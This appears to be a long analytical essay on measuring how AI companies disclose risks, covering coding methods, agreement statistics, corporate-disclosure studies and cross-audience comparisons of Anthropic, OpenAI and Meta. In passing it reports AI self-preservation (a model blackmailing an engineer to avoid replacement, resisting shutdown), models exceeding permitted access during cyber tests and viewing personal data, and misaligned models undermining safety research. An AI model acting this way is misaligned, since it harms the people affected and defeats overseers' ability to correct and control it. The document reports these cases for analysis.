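Researchers first decide which texts to include, such as all of an AI developer's blog posts, safety frameworks, system cards and testimony from one year. This choice affects the results because companies discuss different risks in different places. A count that left out system cards would miss much of what developers publish about models that deceive their testers, and would make the developers look evasive about loss of control. Picking documents by hand is worse, because an analyst who already suspects a company will tend to remember the documents that support the suspicion. A rule such as "every post on the company's news page in 2025" avoids this bias.

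The researchers then choose a unit to count. Suppose a company publishes one long report with 40 sentences about bioweapons, and ten short posts with one sentence each about racing. Bioweapons lead four to one by sentences, but racing leads ten to one by documents. Both counts are accurate. The sentence count measures how much the company says about a subject, and the document count measures how often it brings the subject up. A researcher who picked the unit after seeing the results could therefore support either conclusion.

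The codebook lists the categories and has rules for hard cases. If thieves steal a model and use it to attack a power grid, the developer has lost control of its model, but a careful codebook would classify this as misuse because the danger comes from people. A program that searched for the word "competition" would count both business risks and structural risks. A company that warns investors about being overtaken by rivals is describing a threat to its sales, while a company that says rivalry leads everyone to skip safety tests is describing structural risk.

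Two people then code the same texts separately, ideally with the company's name removed. If they disagree often, the rules are too vague and need rewriting. Finally, the researchers compare the counts with a baseline or with another set of texts, as studies of ExxonMobil did when they compared its public and private statements about climate change.

### Do the coders agree?

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of passages that both coders label the same way, but this is misleading when a subject is rare. Two coders who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time even if they have no idea what they are looking for. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, known as Cohen's kappa:

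*κ* = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Here *A* is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders read 100 passages and decide whether each one mentions cyberattacks. Both say yes to 45 and no to 45, and each says yes to five that the other rejects. They agree on 90 percent. Each says yes half the time, so they would agree on half the passages by chance, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.80.

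Now suppose they look for loss of control in another 100 passages. Both say yes to five and no to 85, and again they split evenly on ten. They still agree on 90 percent, but each says yes only a tenth of the time, so they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82 percent, by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. By a common rule of thumb, the first result is "substantial" agreement and the second is "moderate". Loss of control and structural risk are the most important risks here, but they rarely come up in most corporate documents, so their counts tend to be the least reliable.

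When a passage can have several labels, researchers often use Jaccard similarity instead, which is the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number that either chose. If one coder marks a passage "cyberattacks" and "fraud" and the other marks it "cyberattacks" and "privacy", they share one label out of three, so the similarity is 0.33.

High agreement between coders doesn't prove that they are right. Coders who trained together can make the same mistake, and they can apply a bad rule consistently if it is easy to follow.

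### Scoring the asymmetry

A simple score for emphasis is the natural logarithm of a risk's share of the company's statements divided by its share in the baseline:

score = ln(share of statements ÷ baseline share)

A score of zero means the company gives the risk the same weight as the baseline. The logarithm makes over- and under-emphasis comparable, since twice the baseline share gives +0.69 and half of it gives −0.69.

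The table applies the score to an invented company. The first baseline is a survey of how much harm experts expect from each risk, and the second is a register of past incidents.

| Kind of risk | Share of the company's statements | Share in expert survey | Score | Share in incident register | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 45% | 30% | +0.41 | 60% | −0.29 |
| Loss of control | 50% | 50% | 0 | 36% | +0.33 |
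| Structural | 5% | 20% | −1.39 | 4% | +0.22 |

The company's statements exaggerate misuse and give structural risk only a quarter of the attention it deserves if the survey is the benchmark. If the register is used instead, the same statements underplay misuse and slightly overstate structural risk.

Neither the register nor the survey is a neutral baseline. A register can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and people rarely log an accident as the result of racing even when haste contributed to it. A survey's results depend on whom the researchers ask, and experts who study a danger for a living may rate it highly. These experts also read the developers' warnings, so a company's emphasis can influence the baseline meant to test it. The best protection is to choose the baselines before counting and report the results for all of them. A critic who gets the same result from a survey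 and a register has a much stronger case than one who tried only the survey.

The score also changes easily when there are few statements. If the invented company had made only 20, its 5 percent on structural risk would be one statement, and a second would raise the score from −1.39 to −0.69. Even a company that picked the subjects of its 20 statements at random, in the survey's proportions, would make at most one about structural risk roughly 7 percent of the time.

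A company that never mentions a risk has no score for it, because zero has no logarithm. Researchers can solve this by adding half a statement to the count in every category. A company that never mentions structural risk then scores −2.15 in a set of 20 statements and −4.39 in a set of 200. The difference is reasonable, because a company is much less likely to omit a subject by accident in 200 statements than in 20.

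### What the largest listed companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared companies' public documents with expert ratings of the same risks. They studied the 100 largest listed companies in the world and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents through searches of the companies' websites, annual reports and some extra searching, then checked them for 24 risks from a taxonomy developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A company "acknowledged" a risk if it recognised in any document that the risk existed or was relevant, whether or not it described a response.

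Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all. The researchers estimate that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. Discrimination was the most common subject, followed by weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy and the devaluation of human creativity. These five made up more than half of all acknowledgements.

The baseline came from a companion study by many of the same researchers, in which 272 experts rated each risk over three rounds. One question was how likely the risk was to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments added no new safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The table shows ten of the 24 risks. The last column covers the 13 companies among the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI.

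| Risk | Chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030, according to experts | Acknowledged by the 100 largest companies | Acknowledged by the 13 general-purpose developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 54% | 4% | 31% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety) | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| False information | 52% | 16% | 46% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50% | 35% | 62% |
| Power centralisation | 50% | 0% | 0% |
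| Loss of privacy | 44% | 26% | 69% |
| Discrimination | 39% | 41% | 85% |
| Misalignment (AI acting against human goals) | 39% | 2% | 15% |
| Fraud and scams | 36% | 29% | 46% |
| Toxic content | 29% | 9% | 54% |

Across the 23 risks with usable ratings, severity and acknowledgement were not significantly correlated. Spearman's rho, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. These results give no sign that companies talk more about the risks experts consider most severe. But 23 risks are too few for a precise estimate, and the interval is consistent with anything from a marked tendency to avoid the severe risks to a slight tendency to favour them.

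The experts thought discrimination and misalignment almost equally likely to cause severe harm, at 39.4 and 39.3 percent, yet 11 of the 13 developers acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment. To calculate asymmetry scores, we can use the experts' percentages as a crude measure of the share of attention each risk deserves, and compare that with its share of the developers' 105 acknowledgements. Discrimination then scores about +0.94 and misalignment about −0.76. Weapons and cyberattacks score +0.38, while dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception and self-copying by AI systems, score −0.38.

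Companies mention structural risks least, and none of the 100 largest acknowledged either competitive dynamics or power centralisation. This is unsurprising for a supermarket chain, which is not racing to develop AI. It is harder to excuse for the 13 developers, because the experts rated their responsibility to address racing at 4.8 out of 5. Developers may have legal reasons not to mention power centralisation, since a large technology company worried about competition law would be unwise to write that AI concentrates power in the companies that own it.

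### How far these figures go

In this study, how selective companies appear depends heavily on the baseline. Saeri and colleagues also had the experts rate how vulnerable each industry was to each risk, on a five-point scale. For each additional point, companies were 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge the risk. So although companies neglect important risks when judged against severity, the risks they mention partly reflect their own industry's vulnerabilities. Even so, companies did not mention 77 percent of the risks to which their industry was rated "extremely vulnerable."

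A third baseline, the experts' view of who should deal with each risk, showed no apparent relationship with acknowledgement. For the general-purpose developers, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their ratings all fell between 4.0 and 4.9 out of 5, which is too little variation to show a relationship clearly.

The sample is the most serious limitation for the dispute about AI developers. It includes only publicly listed companies, so OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing. The 13 developers include Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, whose main role in the AI industry, in the researchers' judgment, is developing general-purpose models. They also include Apple, Samsung, Salesforce and the telephone company China Mobile, which do other things as well as developing such models. The figure "15 percent of developers acknowledged misalignment" therefore refers to two companies in a mixed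 group, and it is very weak evidence about the companies that warn most prominently.

The choice of documents probably lowered the figures too. Annual reports made up 41 percent of the collection, and the researchers left out system cards and other reports on individual models, along with interviews and speeches that the company hadn't published as its official position. Meta, for example, counts as silent about the concentration of power even though Mark Zuckerberg expressed worry about it in an interview. The exclusion makes sense in a study of official disclosure, but it means the figure doesn't cover everything Meta's leaders had said.

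The yes-or-no coding also counts one sentence in an annual report the same as a 50-page safety framework, so the figures measure the range of risks a company mentions rather than how much it emphasizes them. The "weapons and cyberattacks" category covers everything from cheaper malware to engineered plagues, so a bank that mentions AI-written malware gets the same mark as a developer that mentions AI-designed pathogens. Ordinary concerns about hacking may account for much of this category's relatively high figure.

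OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a language model, did the first round of coding on 7,085 passages, and the researchers checked a sample of 500 against human coders. Agreement on whether a passage acknowledged any risk (measured by kappa) ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human and from 0.43 to 0.72 between two humans, so the model did at least as well as a second person would have. Agreement on which risks a passage described (measured by Jaccard similarity) ranged from 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a human and from 0.48 to 0.64 between two humans, which still leaves considerable disagreement.

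A human reviewer then reviewed the model's labels and decided the final result for each company on each risk. That should have removed most false alarms, but a reviewer who starts from a model's labels is less likely to notice what the model missed. The researchers also emailed the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents. Of the 173 companies the messages reached, 16 replied.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design. The bank isn't among the 200 companies, but some funders of the MIT research groups behind the study are. The researchers say that no funder influenced the collection or analysis of the data. The results are unflattering to large companies, and anyone can check them using the published data and code.

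### Annual reports in the United States and Britain

Counts based on annual reports cover far more companies but provide less information about catastrophic risk. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual filings by US public companies for words such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. For 2024, 26 percent of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, so many firms that don't sell or build AI list it as a risk, whether out of concern or legal caution.

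The search was precise. The researchers read 385 randomly drawn matches, and only two had nothing to do with AI. They couldn't tell how many relevant passages the keywords missed, because that would have required reading filings the search had not flagged.

Keyword searches can find sentences about AI but can't identify which risks they describe, so two researchers developed a codebook for a smaller sample. It covered 50 companies: the ten largest US technology firms, 20 firms chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk without treating it as part of their business. Of the 495 sentences about AI, 444 concerned risks, most commonly legal and competitive ones. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also found growing attention to cyberattacks, fraud and technical failure, but many of the statements were generic.

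Filings exist to protect investors, so a long discussion of lawsuits in a filing does not show that the company cares more about lawsuits than about public safety. Filings are better for comparing companies with each other, because the same rules apply to all of them.

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, found a similar rise in Britain. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025. They also graded how specific the statements were, because an investor learns almost nothing from a sentence such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". To count as "substantive", a passage had to explain how the harm would come about and name a concrete measure, system or target. Only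 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports met that standard.

Depending on the definition, British companies either became about fifteen times as likely to discuss AI risk or still hardly discuss it. The gap is partly due to how Jaworski and Sutton graded whole reports. Each report got the grade that most of its risk passages had, with ties going to the higher grade, so a report with one detailed paragraph and three vague ones failed. Accepting any report with one specific passage would have produced a higher figure.

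Competition is the clearest example of one label covering two different risks. "Strategic/Competitive" was the most common category in the British reports, appearing in 27.4 percent of them in 2025, while Saeri and colleagues found that none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged competitive dynamics. These results don't conflict, because the British category covers the risk that a company will fall behind in using AI, which is a reason to hurry. Competitive dynamics is the risk that everyone will hurry too much. Someone who compared the two studies by their labels could wrongly conclude that companies often talk about the AI race.

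None of the ten British categories covers loss of control, so the results can't show whether companies mentioned it. Jaworski and Sutton tested the list by having the model create its own labels for 96 passages, and nothing fell outside their categories, which suggests that the subject is very rare in British annual reports. The classification by type of risk is rough, with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.33 to the human labels. One person made those labels, so there is no measure of how well two people would agree, and the researchers revised them after reviewing every disagreement with the model. Small differences between categories, such as 25.7 percent of reports for cybersecurity and 24.2 percent for operational problems, are therefore weak evidence that companies mentioned one risk more than another. The model was much better at detecting whether a passage mentioned AI risk at all, finding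 97 percent of those that did, and the overall trend is based on that detection.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, funded and advised on the study. The institute has an interest in showing that AI risk deserves attention, but the low figure for substantive statements could support either the case for more regulation or the view that annual reports are the wrong place to look.

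### What close reading adds

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, read company texts that the counts leave out. They gathered 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by searching for seven words, such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and finished collecting in July 2025. They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language makes some people's power seem natural or legitimate. They coded the documents with a codebook that two of them refined together, but they used the codes to find patterns and did not publish counts of risks.

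In the quoted texts, Anthropic writes about terrorists using AI to create bioweapons and about systems acting "contrary to the intent of their designers", while Google describes systems that might recognise a conflict with their instructions and deliberately get around the safeguards. At least two of these companies therefore discuss loss of control in their own publications, but it isn't clear from the quotations whether they do so in most documents or in a handful.

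Close reading is better than counting at showing how a company describes a risk. Anthropic, for example, compares testing AI with monitoring radiation at nuclear power stations and flight-testing new aircraft. A coder would record only a mention of danger, but the comparison also suggests, more reassuringly, that AI is like other technologies society has learned to live with by inspecting them. A statement that nobody knows how to inspect AI systems would count as a mention of the same risk but leave readers with the opposite impression.

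De and colleagues also noticed that all three companies write at length about responsibility, which they divide among themselves, users, governments and civil society. The companies write much less clearly about accountability, meaning who has to answer for harm after it happens. Google recommends caution about changing the rules on liability for AI, because the wrong rules "might place unfair blame". Anthropic asks for regulation that is "as surgical as possible". A company could mention every catastrophic risk in proportion to its severity, and score zero on every line of the asymmetry table, without saying who would be accountable for the harm.

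The weakness of the method is that almost any text can fit the interpretation. De and colleagues interpret companies' invitations to outside collaborators as attempts to strengthen the companies' own authority, and their resistance to regulation as an attempt to protect it. Both readings may be correct, but it is hard to think of a statement on the subject that would have counted against them. A reader who started with more trust in the companies might see the invitations as humility. De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and don't generalise.

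Their study also cannot establish selective emphasis, because it has no baseline and reports no frequencies. They argue, for example, that the companies' comparisons with weapons and disasters mostly leave out practical remedies. But they also describe several documents about testing models, monitoring misuse and blocking dangerous requests. Someone would have to count how often each appears to find out which is typical. Close reading could help build the codebook for that count by suggesting categories, such as "names who is liable", that a list of risks would not include.

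### A count of OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements

The three counts rely on lists of public companies, so they omit OpenAI and Anthropic. Stock-market listings would partly solve this. If Anthropic listed in the US, for example, it would have to file an annual report, which could be included in the keyword search that covered thousands of other companies. But a proper test of the complaints against these companies would also have to include their essays, testimony, frameworks and system cards.

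Such a count should keep those types of document separate. Anthropic publishes long system cards, and pooling them with a few pages of testimony would obscure what legislators heard. The count should also compare each company with others over the same months. If every developer began to write about cyberattacks after a major one, more mentions by OpenAI would be poor evidence of a sales strategy.

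Human coders should do more of the coding than they did in the large studies. Saeri and colleagues used an OpenAI model to code passages and Anthropic's Claude to help search for documents. That did little harm when neither company was in the sample. But a model's training could affect how it codes statements by its own developer or a rival. Researchers would have to rule that out by hiding the companies' names and having people independently code a large sample.

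The codebook should separate general statements from specific ones. "AI could be dangerous if developers race" and "we released this model sooner than we wanted to because a rival was about to release one" both mention racing, but only the second describes the company's own conduct. If a developer's statements about misuse were mostly specific and its statements about racing were almost all general, a count of mentions would not show this difference.

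## The same company before different audiences

Counting mentions can show which risks a company discusses, but not whether investors, legislators and the public hear the same account. A cross-audience comparison looks for differences in what one speaker told several audiences about the same subject at about the same time. It uses the speaker's statements to one audience as the baseline for their statements to another, so it doesn't need an expert ranking of the risks.

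### Making the comparison fair

Researchers can compare which risks a speaker raises, who or what the speaker blames for them, how certain the wording is, and what the speaker asks for. For example, an executive might tell a committee that "terrorists will use AI to build a weapon, so you should require tests", and tell investors that "misuse of our products could harm our reputation". The statement to investors leaves out terrorists, softens "will" to "could", and doesn't ask for a law. Counting mentions of misuse would not show these differences, because each statement contains one.

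The comparison fails if something besides the audience changes. The speaker often changes, since a chief executive may write his own essays while lawyers draft much of the company's prospectus. US law requires him to sign the registration statement that contains the prospectus, but his signature doesn't mean he wrote it. The topic can also change. A company that calls its current model safe in one place and future models dangerous in another may be right about both.

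Differences in timing are harder to account for, because people change their minds and the evidence about AI changes within months. The best safeguard is to compare statements made within the same few weeks. It also helps to check what a speaker says on returning to an earlier audience. An executive might warn journalists about extinction in March, talk to investors about productivity in June and warn journalists about extinction again in September. He would have had to change his mind twice for that to explain the shifts, so the audience is the more likely explanation.

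Some differences come from the type of document rather than the company. Researchers can allow for this by checking how other companies' language changes between the same two types. Suppose loss of control takes up 40 percent of a company's passages on AI risk in its essays and 10 percent in its securities filings, while the average for its peers falls from 25 to 5 percent. The company's share fell by 30 percentage points and its peers' by 20, so it seems to have reduced its emphasis more than they did. But it kept a quarter of its original share while its peers kept a fifth, so by that measure it seems to have reduced its emphasis less. Researchers should decide whether to compare percentage-point drops or the proportions kept before they see the figures.

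### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic sent US regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026, amended it five times in private and published it on 26 October. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that regulators' comments can prompt changes during this process. Outsiders therefore can't always tell which warnings the company volunteered.

The most quoted passage in Anthropic's SEC filing is a sentence about extinction, which appears in full in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. The sentence gives no probability, but Amodei has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to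 *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic wrote more directly about loss of control. It told investors that "there is a risk" that AI systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, for example because of misalignment or self-preserving behaviour. It said that behaviour could include resisting shutdown and conduct "resembling blackmail".

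Reporters disagree about whether Anthropic presented the blackmail as something that had already happened. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company acknowledged such behaviour in AI models including its own. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the company was describing future systems and did not say that Claude behaves this way now. The two accounts may rest on different passages, but Anthropic's earlier publications support Mills. The company's May 2025 system card describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional firm and read emails showing that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. Even when the emails indicated that the replacement shared its values, Claude tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 percent of runs.

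Anthropic also warned investors about AI systems that help build their successors. It wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect the misalignment. Flaws passed on to later models could be "difficult to detect or remediate", a phrase quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

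A week later the company amended the filing to say that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. This statement is more informative than the sentence about extinction because it refers to a written threshold and a short period, so later events can show whether it was right.

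### Why risk factors run to so many pages

Much of the press treated the filing as extraordinary. Mills said it contained the "wildest IPO risk factors in history" and counted 69,800 words of them, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the second-longest section she counted, at 50,400 words, was from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that hardly anyone considers a threat to humanity.

SpaceX is a closer comparison because it owns the AI developer xAI. About 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus cover risk factors, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That is 14 percent, compared with 28 percent in Anthropic's published filing. The difference is a poor measure of how much each company's leaders fear AI, because SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, has warned about extinction since before Anthropic existed. Part of the difference must also come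 from SpaceX's large rocket and satellite business.

US rules are supposed to keep these sections short. Companies must describe material risks concisely and add a summary of no more than two pages if the section exceeds 15. Anthropic's section was six times that threshold. Its lawyers had good reason to include so much, because a company can be liable for omissions, while an unnecessary warning does it almost no harm. Lawyers also borrow warnings from other companies' filings. Warnings can help protect a company's forecasts too. The statutory protection for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings, but judges can reach a similar result under their own "bespeaks caution" doctrine.

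The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little consequence until the prospectus exposed it to legal liability. This is true, but liability doesn't make the warning better evidence of what the managers believe. A warning is weak evidence of its author's beliefs if nearly everyone in that position would give it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose lawyers would include a warning of catastrophe 95 percent of the time if the managers believed it, and 80 percent of the time if they didn't. A reader who was 50 percent confident that the managers were sincere should become only 54 percent confident after reading the warning. If 30 percent of sincere executives would write a long essay about the danger, and only 5 percent of insincere ones would, the essay should make the same reader 86 percent confident.

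The wording of a warning can be more revealing than its length. Companies can get into trouble for presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a lawsuit claiming that Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Careful lawyers therefore acknowledge past incidents when they warn of future ones. Anthropic, for example, admitted in roughly these words that people have gotten around its safeguards and may do so again.

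Research on ordinary companies also suggests the text isn't pure boilerplate. John Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu found in 2016 that investors reacted more strongly to risk factors with more specifics, such as names, dates and amounts. By that standard, one of the most valuable disclosures in Anthropic's filing is that four of its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then viewed someone's personal information.

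### Amodei before the public and the Security Council

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. In the almost 4,000-word essay, he warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it, according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. He briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Reuters reported that month that a draft of the prospectus already contained the phrase about existential risks, so the company was preparing its words for investors while Amodei was addressing the public and governments. A change of mind therefore probably doesn't explain the differences.

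| | Prospectus, for investors | Essay, for the public and the industry | Briefing, for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to humanity | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns | AI may outpace people's ability to control it | "I even believe" that AI could endanger humanity, if managed poorly |
| AI that builds AI | Could pass on hidden flaws and outrun safety work | Self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" | Capabilities could accelerate beyond developers' control |
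| Main causes named | Malicious users, autonomous systems, failed safeguards | The pace of the industry | Bioterrorists, and models that developers can't control |
| Action requested | None, beyond weighing the risk before buying shares | Outside evaluators inside companies, and coordination on pace | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common tests, incident reports |

Some of these differences are ordinary tailoring, since the Security Council can negotiate a weapons ban and shareholders can't. At the UN, Amodei's two main risks were misuse and loss of control, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). In a November 2025 television interview, he had listed economic effects before either of them, as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* shows. That difference suits the audiences,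 because unemployment matters to television viewers but is outside the council's remit.

Altman and Clément Delangue, who runs the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, also spoke at the UN that day. Altman warned that AI could concentrate power in too few hands. Delangue called unequal access to powerful AI the "biggest risk" and recommended open-source models as a remedy. The three men had the same audience, so the audience can't explain why they stressed different dangers. Delangue's choice suits his company's business especially well, though he might have founded the company because he held that view.

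### Was the prospectus alarming or evasive?

Zvi Mowshowitz read the same filing as the reporters and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as prosaic. He thought the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

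The two readings are compatible because they have different baselines. Reporters compared Anthropic with other companies that sell shares, hardly any of which mention the end of humanity. Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Amodei spoke to diplomats in the first person ("I even believe"), but the text investors read attributed the concerns to unnamed people.

He is right about the sentence on extinction, but his criticism doesn't fit the whole filing. Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. So it was direct about misuse, fairly direct about loss of control and distant about extinction. This has an innocent legal reason, which is that a company can document that its staff have raised concerns about extinction but would struggle to document the probability of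 extinction. As far as the press accounts show, Amodei gave the Security Council no probability either, so the company wasn't vague only with investors.

The more serious difference concerns what Anthropic would give up for safety. Amodei told the council that the company "will slow down as much as necessary" to make sure each technology it releases is safe. Investors read that the company's success depends on building the best models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. Mowshowitz also takes the investor material to mean that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can help build better ones.

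Both accounts could be literally true, because Amodei's promise was about releases. A company could keep an unsafe model from its customers and still use it internally to develop the next one, and AI that builds AI would be most dangerous in that internal use. A diplomat who heard only the promise might reasonably have thought it covered development too, which would matter to a government deciding whether it could rely on voluntary restraint. Amodei added that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, so he hinted at the limits of the promise without stating them.

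Anthropic gave investors some warning that safety might cost them money. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, states on the cover that the company must balance their financial interests against the public benefit of responsible AI development. That obligation permits a costly pause but doesn't specify when one would be required.

Critics found a similar tension in June. Three days after Anthropic submitted its first draft prospectus, its research institute published *When AI Builds Itself*, which recommended that the world preserve an option to slow or pause frontier development. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on the two documents, rejects the charge of hypocrisy on the grounds that they are consistent if Anthropic believes it would gain nothing by stopping alone. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that governments shouldn't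 accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, because the race results from the companies' own choices.

### OpenAI before legislators

Sam Altman addressed several audiences within two weeks in May 2023, which allows an unusually close comparison of his statements. On 16 May he testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 remark about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs in reply, and another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, told the senators that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

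On 22 May, Altman and two colleagues wrote on OpenAI's website about "the possibility of existential risk", and on 30 May he signed the extinction statement. He used the strongest language with readers already interested in the subject and milder language with senators who could regulate his company. Blumenthal had offered him the easier topic, which makes the milder language less evasive than it looks. Altman also urged the senators to require tests of whether models could copy themselves and escape, which is a loss-of-control risk, though he did not call it that.

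He asked for safety standards, independent audits, and an agency to license the most capable models. A month later, TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) revealed papers that OpenAI had sent to European officials. In one of them, OpenAI argued that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", and that the EU's planned AI Act should not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk.

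OpenAI's paper and Altman's public call for regulation differed in timing and topic as well as audience, so the contrast between them does not prove that he privately opposed regulation, though many readers thought it did. OpenAI sent the paper in September 2022, before it had released ChatGPT or GPT-4. The EU's high-risk category was mainly for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, while Altman wanted licences for models far more capable than GPT-3. In its post of 22 May, OpenAI openly argued that less capable models should not need licences.

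His remarks in London on 24 May are better evidence, because only eight days had passed since the hearing. He told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't, a threat he withdrew within days. The American licensing system was only a proposal, whereas the European law was close to completion and had terms OpenAI disliked. A company that supports regulation in general can sincerely dislike a particular law, but one that only wants to look responsible would behave the same way.

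In August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic dangers and hire outside auditors. These requirements were close to part of what Altman had requested. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate the safety of frontier models, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticize a single provision of the bill.

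A preference for federal rules fits Altman's testimony, in which he asked for a federal agency. But in the same month OpenAI supported another California bill, on labelling AI-generated content, so it didn't object to state AI laws in general. It could still argue that the federal government should handle dangers such as biological weapons. That argument would be more convincing if the company had lobbied as hard for binding federal rules. Instead, in March 2025 it proposed to the White House a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would give companies relief from state laws.

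At his second Senate appearance, in May 2025, Altman called mandatory government approval "disastrous". He was testifying before the Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". The 2023 hearing was about rules for AI and was chaired by a Democrat. Both audiences were senators, so the contrast mainly shows a change over two years. Altman may have become less worried about AI risk or more concerned about Chinese competition, or he may have adjusted to the people in power. Comparing what he told the two audiences can't show which explanation is right.

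On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Three days earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

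If Bores is right, OpenAI's lobbyists were opposing in state capitals what its chief executive had requested in Washington in 2023. Bores has a stake in the dispute, since he sponsored New York's law on frontier AI and a political group partly funded by OpenAI's president campaigned against him. His accusation is still easy to test, because the text of a bill, state or federal, shows whether it requires audits. A federal law that required audits and left state laws in place would restrict OpenAI much more than one that replaced state requirements with weaker ones, but the company could truthfully call either one mandatory regulation.

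### Meta in one week

Meta's leaders have mostly played down catastrophic risk. On 29 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors and analysts on an earnings call that he expected a single AI assistant to reach more than a billion people that year. The next day, Meta filed an annual report warning that generative AI could expose it to problems such as misinformation, bias, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. The list did not include biological weapons or loss of control.

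On 3 February, Meta published its first framework for frontier AI, a document that specialists and governments were the most likely to read. In it, Meta described how AI could contribute to catastrophic cyberattacks and to chemical or biological weapons, and said it would stop developing a model if it judged the risk "critical" and couldn't reduce it.

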